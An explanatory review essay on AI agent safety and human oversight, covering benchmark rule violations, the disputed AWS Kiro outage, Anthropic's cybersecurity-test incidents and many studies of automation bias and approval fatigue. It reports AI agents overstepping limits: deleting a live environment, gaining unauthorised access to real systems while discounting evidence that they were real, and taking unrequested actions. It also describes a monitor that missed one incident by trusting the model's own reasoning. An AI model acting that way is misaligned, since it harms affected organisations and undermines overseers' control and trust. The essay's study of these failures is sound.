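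On τ-bench, the simulated airline service desk, agents were checked against four rules: verify the customer's identity, make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, and resist attempts to get around the airline's policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each company did best. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. By this measure, safety has clearly improved along with capability, while consistency has not.

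The test is too small to reveal much about rare disasters. It runs 26 tasks five times each, for 130 attempts. An agent that broke no rule in 130 independent attempts could still have a true violation rate of about 2%. By comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also acknowledge that the AI model judging violations may be unreliable. A judge that checks only whether the agent followed its policy would also pass the agent that refunds goods nobody has returned.

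### Permitted steps and harmful outcomes

A rule about single actions can miss harm from several actions together. If a shop caps each refund at $50, an agent could pay ten refunds of $45 on the same $100 order without exceeding the cap.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that can read a calendar, move events and send emails. A user enters a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, in its email to colleagues, reveals what the appointment is for. The agent has permission for all three actions, and none is harmful in itself. The leak happens because information from the calendar ends up in the email.

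Doshi and colleagues use STPA to turn this hazard into a precise rule that no email may contain details its recipient is not entitled to see. Software outside the AI model would check every action against the rule. The researchers tested this on a formal model of the agent, using a program that searches every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks when the agent had no such rules. Adding them eliminated the leaks within that search and still let the agent reschedule meetings. The guarantee covers only the formal model, and in practice someone would have to label each piece of data correctly as private or public. Doshi and colleagues recommend the approach for agents with narrow jobs, since it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything.

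*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between three levels. People authorise a task, the software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A log could list 47 approvals without showing what outcome they were leading to.

One of Huang's cases is a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. GeekWire relates that the *Financial Times* cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is routine on a test system, but on a live system it leaves customers without service until the new environment is ready.

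Amazon disputes this account. It blames the interruption on user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and argues that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. The company says the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users change that setting. Amazon rejects the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that that event took place elsewhere in the company.

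In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. According to Gizmodo, the company told the *Financial Times* that the incident was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It could easily be both, because excessive access is more dangerous when an agent decides how to use it. Huang argues that nobody had authorised Kiro to judge that deleting a live environment was the right repair. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a change to the workflow rather than the model.

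Huang's argument fits AWS and the calendar agent better than it fits Replit. The essay attributes the Replit deletion to many unchallenged steps, each plausible on its own, but Lemkin had forbidden any changes.

### When the test set-up and the model both fail

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Their instructions also never specified which systems the exercise covered.

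In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it revised that view in a fuller assessment, concluding that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. It now identifies two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

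Some of the evidence comes from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted the models at various points in the incidents and changed the information they saw. In the most serious case, clearer signs of a real system made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack in the original incident once it concluded that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was within the scope of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

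Correct information would have saved the Mars lander, whose software acted on a false signal. Mythos 5 already had plenty of correct information but discounted it, so better feedback, the usual remedy in Leveson's approach, would probably not have been enough unless it left no room for doubt.

Isolating the test environment probably would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened without the misconfiguration, but it also holds that a model should behave well when other protections fail. Its newer models do this better than Mythos 5, but still not well. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real systems because, in a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only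 after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims that the environment was simulated.

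Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this serious. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one that does, and METR is investigating independently.

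## How people's trust follows, or fails to follow, reliability

Employees at the refund desk see the agent's drafts, most of which are good, but not consistency scores or hazard analyses. They then decide how carefully to read the next draft. Their trust can follow the agent's reliability only as far as the drafts, and whatever else they know about the agent, show how well it works.

### What trust rests on

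The standard account of this process is *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See of the University of Iowa. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior that trust is only one influence on. An employee who distrusts the refund agent may send its drafts unread because forty customers are waiting. Another may trust it but write replies by hand because opening the tool takes too long. So a shop can't tell how much its staff trust the agent just from how often they use it.

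Lee and See hold that trust in a machine rests on its performance (what it has done so far and how dependably), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). An employee might trust the refund agent because its last 200 drafts were right, because they know it compares the order record with the shop's policy, or because they know its developers built it for small refunds. Trust with several of these bases tends to be sturdier than trust with only one.

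Performance alone is a poor guide to how much to trust the agent when its errors go unnoticed. If the agent refunds people who print a return label but never send anything back, every draft looks correct and the employee's trust keeps growing. An employee who understood the process, including when the warehouse software marks an item "returned", would have reason to doubt those drafts. But a misspelt name, which costs the shop almost nothing, might make the same employee distrust the agent for a week.

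Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the system can do. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

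Trust can also be too coarse. Suppose the agent is right on 99% of claims about late parcels and 80% of claims about damaged goods, and four claims in five are about late parcels. An employee who thinks of it as "about 95% right" is correct on average, but trusts it too much on damaged goods and slightly too little on late parcels. Lee and See use "resolution" for how well trust registers such differences, and "specificity" for how closely it is tied to a particular function or moment.

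Some people match their trust to reliability much more closely than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

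A trusting temperament doesn't seem to be the main reason people's trust fails to follow reliability. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more research.

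### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice, and points out that agreement with the AI is not enough by itself to identify either.

To separate them, researchers ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) use the same two ratios under slightly different names:

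Reliance on right advice = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times their first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Rejection of wrong advice = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times their first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose an employee disagrees with the refund agent about 100 claims, and the agent is right about 80 of them. The employee defers to the agent on 72 of those 80 and on 16 of the 20 that the agent got wrong. The employee has then responded correctly to 90% of the right advice but only 20% of the wrong advice, and 76 of the final decisions are correct. An employee who never checked and always deferred would catch none of the agent's errors but get 80 decisions right, and so would score higher on overall accuracy even if the 20 errors included the most expensive claims.

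These ratios require people to answer before they see the AI's answer, but at most refund desks staff see the AI's draft first. Researchers then need a comparison group that works without the AI, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish physicians carry out 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it agreed with it 55.8% of the time, while those who could not see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time.

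The difference was not statistically significant, so the extent of over-reliance remains uncertain. However, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the AI (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%). One of the three authors works for the company that makes the system.

### Why checking falls as the agent improves

Even a careful employee has good reason to check less as an agent gets better. Let p be the probability that a draft is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss that catching it avoids, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. The check therefore pays only if:

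p × d × L > c

Suppose checking a claim costs $2 in employee time and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs the shop about $40 on average. If the agent gets 10% of claims wrong, each check saves an average of $3.20, which is more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 2%, each check saves only $0.64, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is $2 ÷ (0.8 × $40), or 6.25%. An employee who stops checking below that rate isn't necessarily lazy or biased.

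The $40 average can hide very different claims. In this invented example, 1% of claims are large, and the agent is as likely to get a large claim wrong as an ordinary one.

| | Ordinary claim | Large claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 99% | 1% | |
| Loss from an uncaught error | $20 | $2,000 | About $40 |
| Value of a check at 10% errors | $1.60 | $160 | $3.20 |
| Value of a check at 2% errors | $0.32 | $32 | $0.64 |

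An employee who relies on the average checks every claim at first and none later, when the error rate is lower. Yet at both error rates, a $2 check is worth doing on large claims but not on ordinary ones. Of 10,000 claims, 100 are large. At the lower error rate, checking those 100 would cost $200 and save an expected $3,200, but the employee skips them.

Judging whether checking is worthwhile is even harder if nothing marks the dangerous cases in advance. Suppose one claim in 1,000 contains a $5,000 error and looks like any other. Checking would be worth $4 per claim for that error alone. But an employee who has handled 500 claims has about a 61% chance of never having encountered such an error (0.999^500). An employee who hasn't will estimate L from the small mistakes they have seen and conclude that checking is a waste of time. Their estimate may be even lower if they spend the time checking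 but only the shop bears the loss.

The inequality gives the conditions under which a check is worthwhile. People may not reason this way, but the evidence broadly fits. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

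### What people do with wrong advice

In several experiments, researchers planted errors in advice to measure how far people would follow it. One of the clearest, by Dratsch and colleagues, predates most work on language models and is described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

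The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The effect is large, but part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers, and mistakes had few consequences for the participants, so they had less reason to check than they would at work.

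An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

Wrong AI advice has smaller effects in some other tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates. Wrong AI advice overturned initially correct answers at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found across medical fields. Overall, the experts did better with the AI. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made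 the resulting errors larger, as the experts gave the AI's estimates more weight.

Human advice can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. People who cannot easily verify an answer may defer to a source that seems competent.

Wrong advice from AI can do harm in individual cases even when right advice does more good in total, so these studies don't show that people are worse off with AI overall. In a Swedish screening trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists.

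There is also little evidence yet on how people respond to wrong AI advice in ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared notes from physicians with and without a chatbot's help in a real-world trial. It detected no differences in diagnosis, treatment or three other areas, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. But this comparison could easily miss a few wrong suggestions that physicians accepted among many good ones.

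### Whether explanations, training or experience help

If people accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, explanations should help when they make errors easier to spot. The results are mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an earlier randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

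Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, or the top entry on its list. The rates are given as ranges because they varied with whether the explanation was correct.

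| Advice | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The list did worst on both counts. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options may look complete and discourage physicians from considering others. They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. It did compared with the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw a plain answer; they mainly accepted more correct ones. The model was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80% against 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

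In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians first saw a model's answer and then, on a further attempt, its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not undo the harm from misleading answers. A plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis may be as persuasive as the diagnosis itself.

Differences in how hard it is to check the AI's answers probably explain some of this disagreement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Sánchez hypothesises something similar. A radiologist can easily inspect a spot that the AI has marked, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. At the refund desk, a link to the customer's photograph would probably help more than a paragraph on why the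 jacket counts as damaged.

Training did not prevent over-reliance in a trial in Pakistan. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured automation bias among 44 physicians using ChatGPT-4o, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

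*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Since some physicians didn't consult it, and only half the cases contained errors, reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than 14 points. Every participant had taken AI training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

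The West Point results look more favorable to training. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice trials right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in following wrong advice remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so they can't attribute it to West Point's training.

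Experience usually helps, though not always enough. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports with AI estimates of cancer risk. Wrong estimates reduced the share of correct treatment decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% among junior residents, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among senior ones. When the AI was wrong, the juniors' median confidence in it fell from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, while the seniors' fell from 5 to 1. The juniors had some doubt, but evidently they also needed the knowledge to reach a better answer. Even the most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch study got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI misled them.

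A more promising approach is to tell people which cases to check more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this on 72 AI-trained physicians who had access to ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, averaged across three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

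The traffic light gives people an estimate of p for each case instead of one general impression, so they can focus their checking on cases where errors are likely. It would help little when all the models make the same mistake. The trial did not test the traffic light and the benchmark figure separately.

*Trusting the Tool* also notes that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. But deciding first has a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians much less once they had already formed a hypothesis.

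### Too little trust

People can also reject a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues write that the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, dismissed the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In their experiment, cadets were better than the public at rejecting wrong AI advice, but the two groups failed to switch to correct advice at almost the same rate, in about 45% of all trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, since it includes anyone who kept their first answer, perhaps because they were confident in it.

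False alarms are a common cause of undertrust because everyone sees them. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of its alerts were false. Research cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin finds that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat.

An alert that is usually false can still be worth checking. At this rate, staff would have to check about eight alerts to find one real case of sepsis. If each check took five minutes, they would spend about 40 minutes per case found, which seems worthwhile for a condition that can kill, unless they had already recognised the case. The system also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so the absence of an alert was only weak evidence that a patient was safe. A nurse who had learned to ignore the alerts would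 be trusting the system too little, and would also be trusting it too much if they still felt reassured when no alert came.

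## How well people catch an AI agent's mistakes

At many companies, an employee's approval is the last check before an AI agent's work takes effect. Before relying on that check, a company can measure how often reviewers miss the agent's mistakes, much as engineers measure how often a smoke detector misses a fire.

Suppose an employee reviews some of a refund agent's decisions and corrects the errors they notice. The share of claims that still go out wrong is:

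Remaining error rate = agent's error rate × (1 − share reviewed × share of errors caught)

Suppose the agent gets 5% of claims wrong. If the employee reviews half of the claims and catches 80% of the errors in that half, 3% of all claims still go out wrong. Reviewing every claim but catching only 40% of the errors gives the same result.

A more accurate agent doesn't necessarily lead to fewer errors in the finished work. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its claims wrong, and an employee reviews them all and catches 60% of the errors. Then 4% of the claims go out wrong. If the agent's error rate falls to 5%, but the employee relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, 4% of the claims still go out wrong. These numbers are invented, but people do tend to check less as a system improves.

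The formula assumes that errors are as common in the claims the employee reviews as in the rest, so a shop that selects riskier claims for review will do better than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out correct refunds that the employee wrongly rejects.

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the hardest of these numbers to find, because errors that nobody notices don't get recorded. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer finds. For example, a shop could add a few incorrect refunds to an employee's review queue each week and, before any money is sent, cancel those the employee approves.

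### Approving one action at a time

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, and until recently Anthropic's Claude Code did this by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If 3% of the commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

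To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges each command instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The overlap between the commands the testers rejected and those auto mode blocked can be calculated from the published totals.

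| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode had missed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, so adding the testers would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had done as well on auto mode's misses as they did on average, they would have caught about 16 of them, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. The commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

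Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

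Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

Many people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions, and the share of actions they review then falls to about zero. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that in 80 of them users had let every action through without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's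 files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

Reviewing more of an agent's work can catch fewer errors. Suppose an employee catches 60% of the errors in the claims they review when they check a quarter of all claims, but only 12% when they check every claim. They would catch 15% of all errors with the lighter load and 12% with the heavier one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also found that the benefit of review rises and then falls as the amount of review increases, but it used a simulation, not real reviewers.

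Anthropic's study has limits. The company was testing its own product, and it published the results when it made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may not have known what was normal for the project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. They caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so developers working on their own projects could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

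The 89% for auto mode may also be too favourable. In its earlier post, Anthropic tested a previous version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee asked for. The classifier missed 17% of them, but wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. When it missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, someone who asks the agent to "clean up" some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises users to carefully review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

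Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People catch more mistakes when prompts are fewer and clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action, each described in plain language, blocked about 60% of these seven.

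That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome, since 88% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

Yan had another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked them about unrequested actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, yet they felt no less in control. Yan's data do not show why they approved so much more. The result suggests that a shop should not count "the agent will ask first" as a safeguard without checking how people answer.

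### Checking finished work

A reviewer who sees finished work has more information than one who sees a single command, but the work can look complete and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent.

The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not detect. In the remaining two, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and produced a comment naming the problem. Participants could not ignore the visible defects because they had to get the checks to pass before handing in their work. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

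Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39%. They were just as sure when they failed, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where a silent defect remained.

In one task, which resembles the refund desk, the agent had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code left the refunds out. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the total should be zero, while rerunning the supplied example might not. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. In another task, the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back in the same room, and only one of 12 participants fixed it.

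Participants checked the code more than they were required to in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. But in 23 tasks they checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a wrong total. They did not realise what the evidence meant in five of these, but they recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26.

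Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. In the second round they were no more likely to check and their confidence hardly changed, but their checks were more often relevant to what could go wrong.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect directly followed a visible one, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer who has just caught an incorrect refund might go back to skimming after seeing one correct refund.

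Programmers also struggle to judge much smaller pieces of AI-written code. Assertions are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a mixture of correct and incorrect assertions. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

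Explanations in plain English did not help programmers overall. Incomplete explanations made them more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than complete explanations did. This fits the evidence on medical advice, where explanations helped only sometimes.

Developers therefore have good reason to want a check that does not depend on reading the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers have difficulty reviewing agents' code and sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that it is correct. A failed test is very useful evidence, but code can pass its tests and still have defects they don't check for, as happened with all the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

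### How the agent's work is displayed

Many agents keep a trace, a record of the steps they took and their reasons, which a reviewer can in principle read to find mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with three studies at Microsoft, each involving 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

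In the first study, participants saw the full trace, with text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it instead. Participants noticed the estimate in only three of the six, and even then did not reach the right answer. Many complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

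The second study compared three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation display explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. The specification display listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
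|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and then misread a price, and a flowchart of its steps will still look sensible. The specification display gives people something to test the answer against. But each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference between displays.

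In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into one interface and compared it with the ordinary trace. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the trace, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the trace.

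The new interface may have caused some of this false confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even where the trace was wrong, so the ticks gave reviewers no independent check of the agent's work.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed a display that draws on a separate record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's own account. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, and a few steps later asks to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself shows that the file contains raw data.

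Eighty volunteers each saw one of four versions of the approval prompt and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
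| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the information. Spelling out the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Hossain and colleagues also warn that real reviewers will encounter violations far less often, and that habit then becomes the main danger. Anthropic's testers were closer to that situation, since each got one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

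A display like this also depends on the accuracy of the software behind it. The consequences shown in the user study were accurate, but in practice a monitor would have to identify them, and that monitor caught 89% of 120 test violations. A reviewer who learns to trust the monitor might miss the rest.

### What makes review work

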